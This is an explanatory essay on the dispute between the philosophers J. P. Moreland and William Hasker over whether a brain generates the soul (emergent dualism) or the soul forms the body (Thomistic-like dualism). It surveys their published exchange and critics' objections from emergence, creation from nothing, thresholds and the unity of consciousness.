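# J. P. Moreland and William Hasker on whether the brain can produce a soul

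## The two theories of the soul and the published exchange

Substance dualism is the view that a person is, or has, an immaterial soul that is a thing in its own right and not a property of the body. William Hasker and J. P. Moreland both accept this view but disagree about where the soul comes from. Hasker, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Huntington College in Indiana, argued in *The Emergent Self* (1999) that a working brain and nervous system generate the soul, a theory he calls emergent dualism. Moreland, a philosopher at Biola University in California, holds that the soul comes first, gives the body life, directs its growth and produces the brain. Both are Christians who reject materialism, the view that a person is wholly physical, and both think the unity of a person's experience counts against it.

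Moreland and Hasker both hold substance dualism, a less modest view than property dualism. Stewart Goetz, himself a substance dualist, explains the difference in *Soul-Body Dualism and Science*. A property dualist believes in only one thing, the body or brain, and holds that it has both physical and psychological capacities. A substance dualist believes in two things, a soul and a body. Only substance dualism allows that the soul could exist without its body or come to have a different one. Goetz divides substance dualism into a creationist kind, on which God directly creates each soul, and an emergentist kind, which includes Hasker's theory.

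The two theories disagree about a newly fertilised egg, which is a single cell with no neurons. On Moreland's account, a human soul is already present and has begun to direct the cell's development. On Hasker's account, there can be no soul yet, because the nervous system that would generate one does not exist. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin*, a paper on Hasker's theory, places the mind's arrival at "a certain stage of development". The organisation and activity of the brain determine that stage, rather than the time since conception.

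Moreland (2010) discusses a complication about the egg at length in *The Origin of the Soul*. In the first days after fertilisation, when each of its cells could still grow into a whole organism, an embryo can split into identical twins. Some critics conclude that the embryo had no soul before the split, since souls cannot split. Moreland agrees that souls have no separable parts but rejects the conclusion. On his view, either God creates another soul once the split has set up the physical conditions for another body, or the cells already have the potential to give rise to one. Hasker does not face the puzzle at this stage, because on his theory the embryo does not yet have a soul.

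### Hasker's theory: from brain to soul

Emergence is the arrival of something new when parts are arranged and working in the right way. The word covers very different cases. In his chapter *Against Emergent Dualism*, the philosopher Brandon Rickabaugh (2018) collects from Hasker's writings four grades of emergence, which Hasker numbers 0, 1a, 1b and 2.

Grade 0 covers new features, such as a fractal pattern or the structure of a crystal, that follow logically from a new arrangement of the elements. Anyone who knew where every element lay could deduce these features, and nothing has acquired a new power.

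At grade 1a, the parts have to interact. Water is liquid because of how its molecules interact, although no single molecule is liquid. Solidity and transparency arise in the same way. The ordinary laws of physics and chemistry explain all three properties, so the novelty is still modest.

Hasker departs from most physicalists at grade 1b, where interactions among the elements give the whole new causal powers. Only new laws, which come into play when the elements are suitably organised, can describe how the whole behaves. The brain would have an emergent causal power of this kind if atoms and molecules in a thinking brain behaved in ways that a physicist would never expect from their behaviour elsewhere. Hasker himself stresses that this is very different from the emergence of solidity. Rickabaugh points out that Hasker must therefore hold that physics is incomplete and give up the causal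 closure of the physical, roughly the principle that physical events have only physical causes.

At grade 2, what emerges is a new individual, the soul, rather than a feature or power of the brain. The soul results from the right configuration of matter but does not consist of that matter. It also has libertarian freedom, the ability to make choices that earlier causes do not settle. Someone could accept only the first three grades and hold that the brain has remarkable properties but that there is no soul. Hasker also accepts grade 2, mainly because he thinks that a brain, being a collection of parts, cannot be the single subject of a whole experience.

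Hasker often describes the soul as appearing "naturally", given the right organisation and functioning of body and brain, meaning that it isn't added from outside. Rickabaugh finds the word imprecise and suggests that Hasker means "regularly", in the sense that laws link the physical to the mental and a soul comes into existence whenever matter meets their conditions. This correction is fair, and it makes clear that, on Hasker's theory, God may have made matter and its laws but doesn't need to act separately to create each new soul.

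The resulting soul is the conscious self that thinks, feels and decides. It has no material parts but, unlike the soul Descartes described, it has a location in space. Hasker compares it to a field that a physical object generates. The soul depends on the brain. The organism generates and sustains it, and its capacities develop gradually as the brain and nervous system develop. Animals also have souls, which are simpler than human ones because simpler nervous systems generate them.

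In Hasker's theory, the mind also affects the brain. When a diner decides to order a meal, the decision affects which neurons fire, and through them the muscles of the mouth. In *Creation, bugs, and emergence*, Hasker (2021) counts this as an advantage over materialism, because mental states can have physical effects of their own, distinct from the effects of the brain states that accompany them.

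Hasker (2013) argues in *The Dialectic of Soul and Body* that if the soul is a distinct thing, it is at least logically possible for it to exist without the body, even if the brain ordinarily sustains it. The soul might acquire the ability to exist on its own once the brain has generated it, or God might sustain it in place of the brain. Rickabaugh attributes the second possibility to Hasker. It requires less of the soul, and it makes survival a gift rather than something the soul's own nature guarantees.

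Other substance dualists share some of these views. Descartes also thought that soul and body form a close natural unity, and Hasker concedes in *The Emergent Self* that other substance dualists can account for the mind's heavy dependence on the brain. Evidence that injuries or drugs alter thought will therefore not decide between his theory and theirs. Rickabaugh concludes that the only significant difference is the soul's origin, which is about right when Hasker is compared with a dualist like Descartes. Moreland's theory also differs from Hasker's in giving the soul a great deal to do before there is a brain.

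### Moreland's theory: from soul to brain

Moreland adapts his account from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who held that the soul is the form of the body, meaning what makes the body the kind of living thing it is. He has called his view Thomistic substance dualism and, more cautiously, Thomistic-like dualism. Moreland thinks Descartes was wrong to reduce the soul to the mind. If the soul is only the thing that thinks, it has no part in digestion or growth, and the body becomes a machine that happens to have a thinker attached. In Moreland's view, the soul is responsible for the activities of life in general, and the mind is one of its faculties, by which he means a natural grouping of its capacities.

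This allows for a soul that does not yet think. The faculty of mind may need certain states of the brain and nervous system to function, but the soul does not need them to exist. Moreland applies the same reasoning to frozen embryos, in which he thinks a soul can be present with all its powers dormant. Both philosophers can therefore agree that a foetus without a working brain has no thoughts. Hasker infers that no thinker has come into being, while Moreland holds that the thinker already exists but lacks the working brain it needs to think.

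Moreland holds that the soul contains, as part of its nature, an ordered set of capacities for developing a body. These govern the sequence of changes through which the organism grows. DNA and other chemical parts and processes are tools that the soul uses. Moreland calls them instrumental causes, which contribute to a result as a saw contributes to a table. The soul itself is the first efficient cause of the body's development, the agency that brings it about, and also its final cause, the end for which the organs have the structure they have. A heart, on this view, is literally for pumping blood, and it grows as it does because the soul's nature requires that function. Moreland's formula for this is that function determines form. He does not deny that genes affect an organism's traits, but he does deny that the chemistry is the whole or primary cause.

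Moreland holds that the body could not exist without the soul, though the soul could exist without the body. He therefore takes the soul to be the one substance in a human being, rather than one of two separable substances or part of a single substance that combines soul and body. The body is a physical structure that the soul has formed and keeps alive, and it is a human body only because the soul is fully present in every part of it. Moreland and Hasker both put the soul where the body is, so they do not disagree about its location in space.

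Moreland holds that the soul begins at fertilisation, whether God creates it directly at that point or, on an alternative he also develops, it arises from the parents through reproduction. This departs from Aquinas, who thought that the human soul replaced an earlier, merely animal soul in the womb, some 40 days after conception for a male and 80 for a female. Hasker identifies two further departures. Moreland holds that every living thing, even a blade of grass, needs an immaterial soul, and that the soul is necessary both for building the organs and for running them. In Aquinas's account, most of the basic structures are already in place when the human soul arrives.

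Hasker compares Aquinas's position, Moreland's and his own by how much each attributes to matter. Aquinas thought that matter, with the forms proper to plants and animals, could account for everything up to human reason, and that human reason required a divinely created soul. Moreland attributes more to souls than Aquinas did. Hasker attributes more to matter, and thinks its own powers are sufficient for human life in all its aspects, including the soul. Although Hasker is a party to the dispute, his comparison is accurate, and it explains why he has to defend his claims about matter while Moreland has to defend his about souls.

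### The exchange in print

The exchange between Hasker and Moreland runs through book chapters, a lecture and journal symposia over more than two decades, and other people wrote much of the case against Hasker. Moreland took no part in the first round, a 2000 symposium on *The Emergent Self* in the journal *Philosophia Christi*, where Hasker replied to criticism from Nancey Murphy, Stewart Goetz and Keith Yandell. Dilley (2003) followed in *Faith and Philosophy* with a paper he offered as both a tribute to Hasker and a critique.

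In *Consciousness and the Existence of God*, Moreland (2008) argues that consciousness is evidence for God and devotes a chapter each to five rival accounts of its origin, those of John Searle, Timothy O'Connor, Colin McGinn, David Skrbina and Philip Clayton. Several of these accounts rely on emergence, but Moreland does not give Hasker a chapter. In the preface, he thanks Hasker, among others, for comments on parts of the manuscript or on related talks. Two years later, Moreland's article on the origin of the soul compared three views but did not include emergence from a functioning brain.

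Hasker made the disagreement explicit. On 11 May 2013 he lectured at Biola, Moreland's own university, on Aquinas's account of the soul and then Moreland's, and closed by recommending emergent dualism instead. The lecture appeared in the collection *Contemporary Dualism* in 2014. Goetz, the appointed commentator, leaned towards direct creation by God but said he could live with Hasker's account, and regarded the matter as a "family dispute". In the 2016 collection *Neuroscience and the Soul*, each man debated someone else: Hasker argued with O'Connor over the unity of consciousness, and Moreland with Jason Runyan over mental causation.

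Moreland and Hasker came closest to confronting each other directly in *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* (2018), which Moreland edited with Jonathan Loose and Angus Menuge. In the part on emergent dualism, Hasker defends the view and Rickabaugh criticises it. Rickabaugh thanks Moreland and three others for comments, but the objections are Rickabaugh's own. In the part on Thomistic dualism, Edward Feser expounds Aquinas, Moreland defends his own version, and Hasker criticises the Thomistic family of views. The volume has no chapter by Moreland against emergent dualism. Both men also contributed papers to a *Philosophia Christi* symposium in the same year.

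Rickabaugh and Moreland attack Hasker's theory directly in *The Substance of Consciousness*, which Baylor University dates to November 2023. The chapter on the unity of consciousness has a section of about a page headed "Not All Simple Souls Will Do: Contra Emergent Substance Dualism". An earlier chapter raises a longer series of difficulties for emergent properties, including the complaint that "emergence" is just a label, a sorites problem and a combination problem. Rickabaugh had raised all three against Hasker in 2018. Both sides still defend substance dualism, and Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, lists Hasker's theory among its forms, next to those of Descartes and Aquinas. Hasker does not appear to have published a reply to the book.

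## Whether matter could have the power to make a soul

In Hasker's theory, ordinary matter produces something immaterial once it forms a working brain. Other substance dualists object that nobody can explain how this happens, that only God can make a thing out of nothing, and that a single particle would sometimes determine whether a soul exists. Moreland makes his own general argument against emergence, aimed mainly at naturalists.

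### Whether "emergence" explains anything

The complaint that "emergence" is only a label began as a criticism of John Searle, who thinks that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain. Searle compares it to the liquidity of water. Dallas Willard, in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, finds four differences between the two cases:

- Physicists can describe how molecules make water liquid or make it boil. Brain researchers have found only correlations between brain events and experiences.
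- The behaviour of the molecules makes sense of the liquidity. Nothing about the activity of brain cells would lead anyone to expect a mood or the look of a colour.
- People can tell that water is boiling without any theory, but nobody who examines a brain finds a thought there.
- Searle needs mental states to act on the brain cells that cause them, and liquidity does not seem to act on molecules in this way.

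Rickabaugh extends Willard's criticism from consciousness to the soul. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain how one thing arises from another, we have to say what it is about the first that would produce the second.
2. Nobody can say what it is about brain activity that would produce a soul.
3. So the statement that the soul emerges from the brain does not explain where the soul comes from.

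Rickabaugh doesn't expect further research to help, because philosophers define emergent things as those that no one could predict even with complete knowledge of the parts. He also suspects that emergent dualists' explanation is circular. They think a soul appears when matter reaches the right stage of complexity, but this explains nothing if "the right stage" only means the stage at which souls appear. He quotes Dean Zimmerman, who defends emergent dualism but admits that the details of how brains generate souls remain speculative.

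Hasker accepts much of this. He warns against using familiar examples of emergence, such as crystals, to support more ambitious claims, so the contrast with water damages his position much less than Searle's. But he denies that the emergence of the mind is simply "brute". He holds that there must be laws stating when it happens, although we can find evidence for them only where minds have emerged. He adds that something we judge inexplicable may later be explained. Nineteenth-century chemists could not have predicted that water would be liquid at room temperature, but quantum mechanics later made this predictable. He thinks the mind is a harder case because physical laws do not refer to meaning or purpose.

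The appeal to laws answers the worry that the account is circular. A law could describe the right stage in physical terms, perhaps as a pattern of connections and firing among neurons, and it would then be informative to say that a soul appears whenever that pattern occurs. But Hasker offers no such law, and even if he did, we would learn from it only when souls appear, not how. His argument from the unity of consciousness doesn't explain how either. If it works, it shows that the thinker is immaterial, which Moreland also believes, but not whether a brain produced it.

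Rickabaugh's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that emergence explains the soul's origin, but it does not show that brains cannot produce souls. Soul-creationists cannot describe how God directly creates each soul either, but they have the advantage of naming a cause that both sides agree is powerful enough.

### Creation from nothing

Hasker's soul does not consist of the brain's matter, which raises the question of what, if anything, it is made from. Commenting on Hasker's 2013 lecture, Goetz described it as emerging *ex nihilo*, Latin for "out of nothing". The objection can be put in this way:

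1. If a brain produces a soul that is not made from anything already in existence, the brain creates the soul from nothing.
2. Only God has the power to create from nothing.
3. So a brain cannot produce a soul of this kind.

Goetz's view is milder than the second premise. He thinks the power to make a soul would be a "remarkable power" for a material thing to have and is uneasy about attributing it to matter, but he is open to being convinced that a complex arrangement of matter produced him. Rickabaugh is less accommodating, suggesting that the ability to create from nothing is one of the qualities that make God great and calling it "theologically bizarre" to think that matter has it.

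Hasker disputes both premises. His theory leaves open how the soul comes into existence. The organism might transfer energy to it, or every piece of matter might have a mental aspect and these aspects might somehow combine. In either case the soul would come from something. Both suggestions have drawbacks, though. A soul made of the body's energy looks less immaterial than a dualist would want, and a soul assembled from many small mental aspects looks like a thing with parts.

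His other reply is better. If God built this purpose into matter, an organism that generates a soul is doing what God designed it to do and takes nothing away from him. Even if only God can create from nothing unaided, he might be able to give that power to something else. Dilley (2003), in *A Critique of Emergent Dualism*, prefers Descartes's dualism to Hasker's but grants that Cartesians can accept a God who gives matter the power to produce souls.

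Hasker also argues from God's greatness. He considers a universe in which animals with experiences evolve from inorganic matter and reproduce without a special divine act each time. He thinks this universe would be better than one with no animals, with unconscious animals, or with animals that need a miracle to breed, so it would be good for God to have the power to create it. He concludes that we should expect a perfect being to have that power unless someone can show that it is logically impossible.

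This puts the burden of proof on the critic, which is reasonable when the critic has only a vague sense that matter could not make a soul. It cannot establish that the power is possible, because Hasker has to assume that it is before he can attribute it to God. It also has no force for anyone who doesn't believe in God, but Moreland, Goetz and Rickabaugh all do.

*Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* gives a more technical version of the objection and concludes that matter would have a creative power that God lacks. Suppose that one group of particles gives rise to Sam's soul, and that a different but exactly similar group could have done so instead. Then both groups might have been active at once in different places, producing two souls with an equal claim to be Sam's. Since one soul cannot be two, Sam's soul could only have come from one particular group of particles. It seems to follow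 that God could not make that very soul without first making those particles.

This argument depends on the philosopher Saul Kripke's disputed principle that a thing could not have had a different origin. Even if the principle is true, the result is less of a problem than it sounds. According to the same paper, God could not make a particular magnetic field without making the particular magnet, yet nobody concludes that magnets can do something God cannot, since God makes the magnet. On Hasker's theory, God also makes the particles.

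### The soul that depends on one particle

Rickabaugh asks us to imagine God assembling a brain one particle at a time, with each particle active as soon as it is in place. Let *n* be the number of particles, properly arranged, that a soul requires. At *n* − 1 there is an organ just short of a working brain, and no soul. God adds the last particle and a soul appears. The argument is then:

1. If emergent dualism is true, some arrangement of *n* particles produces a soul, although the same arrangement with one particle missing does not.
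2. No metaphysically significant difference exists between the two arrangements.
3. The difference between having a soul and having none is too great to rest on an insignificant one.
4. So emergent dualism is false.

Hasker's natural reply is that organisation and functioning matter, not the number of particles. Rickabaugh anticipates this and says that the *n* − 1 particles are already organised, so whether a soul appears still depends entirely on adding the last one in the right place.

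That last step is a mistake. When a motion needs 51 votes, the fifty-first voter has no more power than any of the other fifty, and any of them could have voted last. In the same way, all *n* particles together would produce the soul, and the one that God happened to add last would contribute no more than any other.

Ordinary physical thresholds also show that a small addition can matter a great deal. In a lump of uranium below a certain size, too many neutrons escape and any chain reaction dies out, but in a slightly larger lump the reaction sustains itself and grows. The underlying quantity changes smoothly, however, so with one atom more than the critical amount, the reaction would grow so slowly that for a long time nobody could tell the lump from one without the extra atom. Physicists can also calculate where the threshold lies. A soul, by contrast, either exists or does not, and no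 calculation from the properties of particles would show why it should first exist at *n*.

Two further points reduce the difficulty. On Hasker's theory, a soul's capacities develop gradually with the nervous system, so the first soul to appear in a developing organism might be able to do almost nothing, even though the step from no soul to a soul would still be absolute. The laws might also be probabilistic. Johnson (2014), in *In Defense of Emergent Individuals*, describes a related theory on which a physical state may have only a certain probability of producing an emergent one. An emergent dualist could likewise hold that each added particle makes a soul a little more likely, so no particular number of particles would mark the boundary.

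The emergent dualist is left with a law that has an exact, unexplained cut-off or scale of probabilities. Such a law is unattractive but not incoherent. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* describes the work of Trenton Merricks, who imagines a world in which particles make up a larger object only when a loud whistle sounds. The whistle is either sounding or not, so there is always a fact about whether the larger object exists, however gradually the particles come together. Merricks was defending composite organisms, not souls, but an emergent dualist can use the same reasoning.

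Goetz raises the same problem about evolution. Hasker finds it hard to believe that God creates a soul for every termite and mosquito, and Goetz replies that Hasker must also say where, among such creatures, matter first became complex enough to make souls. Dilley is puzzled that Hasker takes no position on this, since scientists ought to be able to look for a soul that has a location and energy.

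### The magnet and its field

Hasker's best-known illustration is that the brain generates its field of consciousness as a magnet generates its magnetic field. The magnetic field differs in kind from the iron that produces it and extends through a region of space, as Hasker thinks the soul does. It depends on the magnet but can also act on the magnet's particles. The comparison therefore counts against the view that a thing can never produce something of a different character that then affects it.

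As Dilley reports, Hasker himself concedes in *The Emergent Self* that the magnet comparison fails in some ways, because the fields of physics are not emergent in the strong sense that the mind requires, do not seem to have the mind's unity, and give no sign of purpose or freedom. Closer to Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience, Conscious Self, Causal Mind Requires a Brain-Generated Nonphysical Substance*, an online summary of the theory, adds that the physics of a field's source fully describes the field. This last failure matters most here because magnet and field are both physical and the same theory covers both, so the comparison gives no example of something physical producing something nonphysical.

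Dilley thinks the comparison also creates problems for Hasker. Hasker places the mind in a region at least large enough to include the parts of the brain it interacts with, and suggests that mind and brain exchange energy. Dilley replies that a suitable instrument could then detect the mind, so the failure to detect it becomes evidence against it. He also fears that experiences would no longer be private, because someone using the instrument might learn what it is like for another person to see green. And if energy passes between mind and brain, Hasker has to explain how this is consistent with the conservation of energy. Hasker himself had defended Descartes's followers on this point by asking why a soul should need to absorb energy at all.

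The worry about privacy is the weakest of these. Dilley allows that a future scientist might read Smith's thoughts from Smith's brain without knowing what it is like to be Smith, and the same could be true of a scientist who measured Smith's soul. The worries about detection and energy are more serious. Hasker expects critics to call such a mind "physical" and regards this as a dispute about a word, as long as nobody uses it to deny what he says about consciousness. That is fair, but it does not settle whether the energy exists, which physicists could in principle find out.

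### Powers already present in matter

Hasker maintains that the powers which emerge in a brain were "already implicit" in its physical material, because otherwise their appearance would be magic. On his view, matter had the potential to produce minds long before brains existed, but this potential is realised only when matter is suitably organised. Rickabaugh infers that Hasker is committed to protopanpsychism. Panpsychists believe that the basic constituents of the world, perhaps quarks and photons, have experiences. Protopanpsychists believe only that these constituents have something not yet mental that can give rise to minds.

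The description is accurate but less damaging than the name suggests. Johnson quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn, who defines a protomental property as one that can give rise to mental properties without being mental itself. Anyone who thinks that matter produces minds through its own powers believes in protomental properties in this sense. On Hasker's theory, an oxygen atom can help to form a brain without being even faintly conscious, just as it can help to form water without being wet.

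Rickabaugh's point is stronger as a comment on how scientific the theory is. If matter contains powers that physicists cannot detect outside a working brain, it is not quite the matter that physics describes. Hasker more or less agrees, writing that if matter can give rise to consciousness, there is much more to its nature than physicists have discovered. This weakens his claim that emergent dualism fits the sciences better than its rivals. He can still point to its fit with evolution, but he has to add something to physics to get that fit.

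### Moreland's case against emergence

Moreland's criticisms of emergence mostly concern naturalism, roughly the view that the natural world studied by science is all there is. In *Searle's biological naturalism and the argument from consciousness*, Moreland (1998) attacks Searle's claim to have a naturalistic theory of how mental things emerge. In *Making Precise Why a Naturalist Should Eschew Emergent Properties*, Moreland (2022) again argues against naturalists who accept emergence.

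Moreland gives the fullest version of this argument in *Consciousness and the Existence of God*. He argues that naturalists claim to explain the world better than anyone else and should therefore accept only what their methods can explain. Those methods rely on publicly observable evidence and explain large things by combining small ones. He borrows a test from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which requires a naturalist either to show that the physical account of the world implies that a thing exists or to deny that it exists. Density passes the test because an object's mass and volume fix its density. Moreland argues that consciousness fails it, and that calling consciousness "emergent" names the problem without solving it.

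Most of this argument doesn't apply to Hasker. He doesn't believe that the physical account of the world is complete, so he has no reason to deny things that it doesn't imply. He even cites Moreland's work to support his own claim that nobody knows how a purely material thing could be conscious. Moreland concludes that the regular connection between brains and consciousness is evidence for God, which also fits Hasker's view that God set up the connection by giving matter its powers.

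The same thing happens with another theist, Timothy O'Connor, whom Johnson defends against Moreland. O'Connor and Jonathan Jacobs hold that when particles reach a certain complexity, a new individual comes into existence with mental powers of its own. Unlike Hasker's soul, this individual is still made of the particles. Moreland objected that the theory involves a weak panpsychism, which brings it closer to theism than to naturalism. Johnson answers that O'Connor is a theist and that the theory's defenders never committed themselves to naturalism in Moreland's strict sense. He also thinks Moreland wrongly took the theory to mean that mental states exist first and then bring the individual into being, so that a person's first thought would belong to nobody. Moreland's objection about the first thought would not apply to Hasker anyway, because he holds that the soul emerges first and its thoughts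 come afterwards.

One of Moreland's arguments against O'Connor might still apply to Hasker. Moreland holds that the link between brain states and experiences could have been otherwise, because we can conceive of the same brain state producing an experience of red instead of blue. Johnson doubts that everything we can conceive of is possible. Whether the argument applies to Hasker depends on whether the laws linking brains to souls are necessary, which Rickabaugh says Hasker leaves unclear. It applies if the powers belong to matter's nature, since the link then looks necessary, but not if God could have given the same matter different powers.

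The label objection also applies to Hasker, because belief in God does not explain how a brain makes a soul. The argument about creation from nothing is harder for Moreland to use because, as Hasker points out, Moreland has written that the union of sperm and egg can give rise to the emergence of a soul. Rickabaugh and Moreland discuss "Emergence Ex Nihilo", brute facts and sorites problems (puzzles about thresholds) under the heading "Naturalistic Emergence", which suggests that there, too, they had naturalists in mind.

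## Whether a brain made of parts could produce one undivided soul

Hasker and Moreland agree that a brain cannot be the thing that has a person's experiences, because it is a collection of parts. But Hasker thinks a brain can produce a soul that has them. Rickabaugh argues that the reasons for denying that a brain can have a unified experience are also reasons for denying that it can produce a unified soul.

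### The argument both men accept

Suppose that a woman at a concert sees a red stage light while a violin plays a high note. She has the colour and the sound together, as parts of one experience, and can notice that the light came on just as the note began. The argument from the unity of consciousness starts from cases like this:

1. The woman has one experience that includes both the red and the note.
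2. Something has that whole experience.
3. If her brain has it, then either a single part of the brain has the whole experience or different parts have different pieces of it.
4. No single neuron or atom has the whole experience.
5. If one part had only the red and another had only the note, nothing would have them together.
6. So the thing that has the experience is not her brain.

In his 2013 lecture, Hasker supports the fifth step by supposing that each bit of a conscious state has its own neuron. We would still need to know what is aware of the whole state. If one person sees a light and someone in another room hears a note, nobody has both experiences, and Hasker thinks the same problem arises when the work is divided among neurons. In *Concerning the Unity of Consciousness*, he calls the argument a "serious and perhaps insuperable obstacle" to materialism.

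A materialist will probably object that the third step leaves out the possibility that the brain as a whole has the experience although no part does. A choir can be loud without any loud singers. Hasker's answer relies on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's principle that a system's properties consist of the properties of its parts and the relations between them. The choir's loudness consists of many quiet voices sounding at once, but it is hard to say which facts about separate neurons could make up the woman's single experience. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* identifies this principle as the weakest part of the argument. Merricks rejects it and holds that a composite organism can have powers that its parts do not determine, in which case the organism itself could have the experience.

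The same paper discusses an objection from Warren Shrader, who denies that having two experiences at once means having them as one, since someone can believe two things without ever putting them together. The paper replies that experiences are unlike beliefs, because people can believe contradictions but cannot experience them. Hasker's argument can start from a single case of unified experience, without a general rule, and the woman at the concert does experience the colour and the sound together.

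According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*, Kant denied that we can infer from the unity of consciousness what minds are made of. He found it no easier to understand how a simple thing could have a unified consciousness than how a system of parts could. If he was right, neither Hasker nor Moreland can argue from that unity to an undivided soul.

Moreland argues similarly about sight. Closer To Truth's *Moreland's Christian Soul* quotes him as denying that parts of a brain, each aware of part of a scene, could account for "the single, unitary awareness of the entire visual field". He also has a second reason to think the soul is simple. Commenting on Hasker's lecture, Goetz reported Moreland's view that we are directly aware of ourselves as simple, and that this awareness explains why, for example, losing half of one's brain would not seem to leave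 half a person. Moreland could therefore still believe in a simple soul even if Sellars's principle were false.

### Whether the soul's unity has to come from the brain

Rickabaugh and Moreland title section 6.3.8 of *The Substance of Consciousness* "Not All Simple Souls Will Do", asserting that simplicity is not enough and that emergent souls are unacceptable.

Rickabaugh's 2018 chapter gives two arguments about unity. The first starts with the combination problem, a standard difficulty for panpsychists, who have to explain how the tiny experiences of particles could add up to one human experience. Hasker himself objects that panpsychists never explain how bits of "mind-dust" fuse into a single mind. Rickabaugh replies that Hasker has to explain how billions of bits of matter with no experiences produce a single mind, which seems at least as hard.

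Hasker's problem differs from the panpsychist's, though. A panpsychist thinks that small experiences make up the large one, so it matters that experiences don't seem to add together. On Hasker's view, the soul doesn't consist of neurons or anything they contribute, so he has nothing to combine. He would face the panpsychist's problem only if he adopted his own suggestion that the soul might form from the mental aspects of many pieces of matter. Rickabaugh accepts that, so far, he may have shown only that emergent dualists need to give an explanation.

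He then offers an argument meant to refute the theory:

1. If emergent dualism is true, facts about the unity of the brain wholly ground facts about the unity of the soul.
2. Facts about the brain cannot wholly ground facts about the unity of the soul.
3. So emergent dualism is false.

To ground a fact is to be what makes it so. The positions of the bricks ground the shape of a wall.

Rickabaugh distinguishes two kinds of unity to support the claim that the brain cannot ground the soul's unity. Things have functional unity when their parts work together towards some end, as the parts of a clock do. Something has metaphysical unity only if it has no separable parts. A soul's intellect, emotions and will could not exist outside it, whereas the atoms of a brain could exist elsewhere. Rickabaugh says that, on Hasker's view of matter, the brain is an aggregate and has at most functional unity.

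This is a fair description of the brain as Hasker conceives it, so the argument depends on whether he has to say that the brain's unity grounds the soul's. Rickabaugh gives two reasons to think he does. First, Hasker writes that the field of consciousness divides "as a consequence of" the organism's division, which suggests that the soul gets its structure from the body. Second, Hasker says that emergent powers are already implicit in matter, and Rickabaugh thinks he should say the same about unity.

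Neither reason is convincing, because causing a thing to exist is different from grounding its nature. A bricklayer can build a flat, rectangular wall without being flat or rectangular. When Hasker writes that the soul divides as a consequence of what happens to the body, he is most naturally read as making a causal claim. His remark about powers doesn't help Rickabaugh either, since matter could have the power to produce something undivided without being undivided itself.

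An atom has many parts, but it can emit a photon, a particle of light that has no parts as far as physicists know. This shows that an effect can lack parts even when its cause has them. It does not make it likely that brains produce souls, since the atom loses energy when it emits a photon and a well-tested theory describes the process.

Moreland would also find the grounding argument awkward to use. When he sets out the traducian view, that the soul comes from the parents, he writes that belief in a substantial soul places no "a priori limits" on the physical conditions that can give rise to one, and that we must look to empirical study or revelation instead. He draws a comparison with sodium and chlorine, which on one view of chemistry give up their own natures and acquire a new one when they form salt. Moreland could answer that egg and sperm already have "soulish" potential and are not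 mere aggregates of matter. But then his objection to Hasker would be about the powers of matter, not the number of parts in a brain.

Rickabaugh expects Hasker to loosen the tie between soul and brain, and warns that this would weaken his explanation of why brain damage can disrupt the unity of the mind, which Hasker thinks his theory explains especially well. But a causal tie can be as close as Hasker likes. He does have to explain why cutting a brain in half might divide the soul when the brain's merely having billions of parts does not. The obvious answer is that a single soul depends on the parts working together. Functional unity would then be an important cause of the soul's unity, but the two would still be different kinds of unity.

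Hasker objects that the brain has no place where all of a person's experiences come together. Dilley raises the same difficulty for the soul, asking where experiences come together if the soul is a field spread through space. Zimmerman's answer is that the soul may be an extended simple, a thing that fills a region without being made of smaller things. Moreland needs something similar, since he thinks the soul is fully present in every part of the body. The magnetic field is a poor model for this, because it can be strong at one end of a magnet and weak in the middle, and no one thinks the whole field is present at each point.

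### The problem of too many souls

Remove one atom from the edge of a chair and what remains is still a chair. Yet that slightly smaller collection of atoms was there all along, inside the original. The philosopher Peter Unger used examples like this to argue that wherever there seems to be one material thing there are billions of overlapping candidates. Rickabaugh applies the point to Hasker's theory:

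1. If emergent dualism is true, a soul emerges wherever parts of the right kind have a sufficiently complex arrangement.
2. A brain contains billions of overlapping regions that meet this condition.
3. So, if emergent dualism is true, many souls should emerge from every brain.

He supports the second premise with medical cases. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of the brain, and many of these patients recover normal cognitive function. He also cites John Lorber's study of 600 patients treated for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. In 60 of them, fluid filled at least 95 per cent of the skull, and half of those 60 reportedly had above-normal intelligence.

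These cases show that a smaller brain can be enough to produce a soul when the rest is missing, but not that the same region produces its own soul while working as part of a larger brain. An emergent dualist could propose a law on which only the largest connected system produces a soul. Rickabaugh would call this restriction ad hoc, and it does look ad hoc unless there is an independent reason to believe it.

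Unger's puzzle is also a problem for materialists, since billions of overlapping brains would seem to make billions of thinkers. Zimmerman uses it as an argument for souls. He accepts that many overlapping patterns of neural firing may each be enough to produce a soul, but suggests they all produce the same one. The soul would then be overdetermined, meaning it would have more than one sufficient cause, as a death does when two bullets strike at once and either alone would have been fatal.

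Rickabaugh allows that this might work for patterns of activity but says his problem concerns the brain regions themselves. This reply is weak because, on Hasker's theory, a region helps to produce a soul only by being active. If many patterns of activity can share one soul, so can the regions in which they occur. Rickabaugh's argument also has a gap, as Zimmerman's suggestion makes clear. Even if every suitable region produces a soul, it does not follow that each produces a different one, just as four siblings can all have the same mother.

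Hershenov (2023), in *A Divine Alternative to Zimmerman's Emergent Dualism*, applies the objection to brain regions that do not overlap. Each hemisphere could apparently support a conscious person if surgeons transplanted it into a separate body, yet the two hemispheres in an ordinary head support only one person. Hershenov finds it implausible that they overdetermine a single soul, especially in an imagined case where each had its own soul before surgeons joined them. Each hemisphere would have to stop the other from producing a soul, while neither stopped the whole brain from producing one.

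Hasker has an additional reason to worry about the hemispheres, because he gives souls a location. As in the argument about Sam's soul, groups of particles in separate places would produce separate souls. This argument applies to the hemispheres, but largely not to overlapping regions, whose souls would be in almost the same place.

Still, "nullification" may be the wrong word. When two drops of water touch, they become one drop without either preventing the other from being a drop. Likewise, connected hemispheres constantly exchange signals and may count as one working system with one soul. The case is harder when two souls already exist. Hershenov supposes that one part of a foetus's brain begins to feel, then a separate part does, and later new neurons link them. Either one soul ceases to exist, or both do, or the child has two. He sees nothing in the neurons that would determine which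 of these happens.

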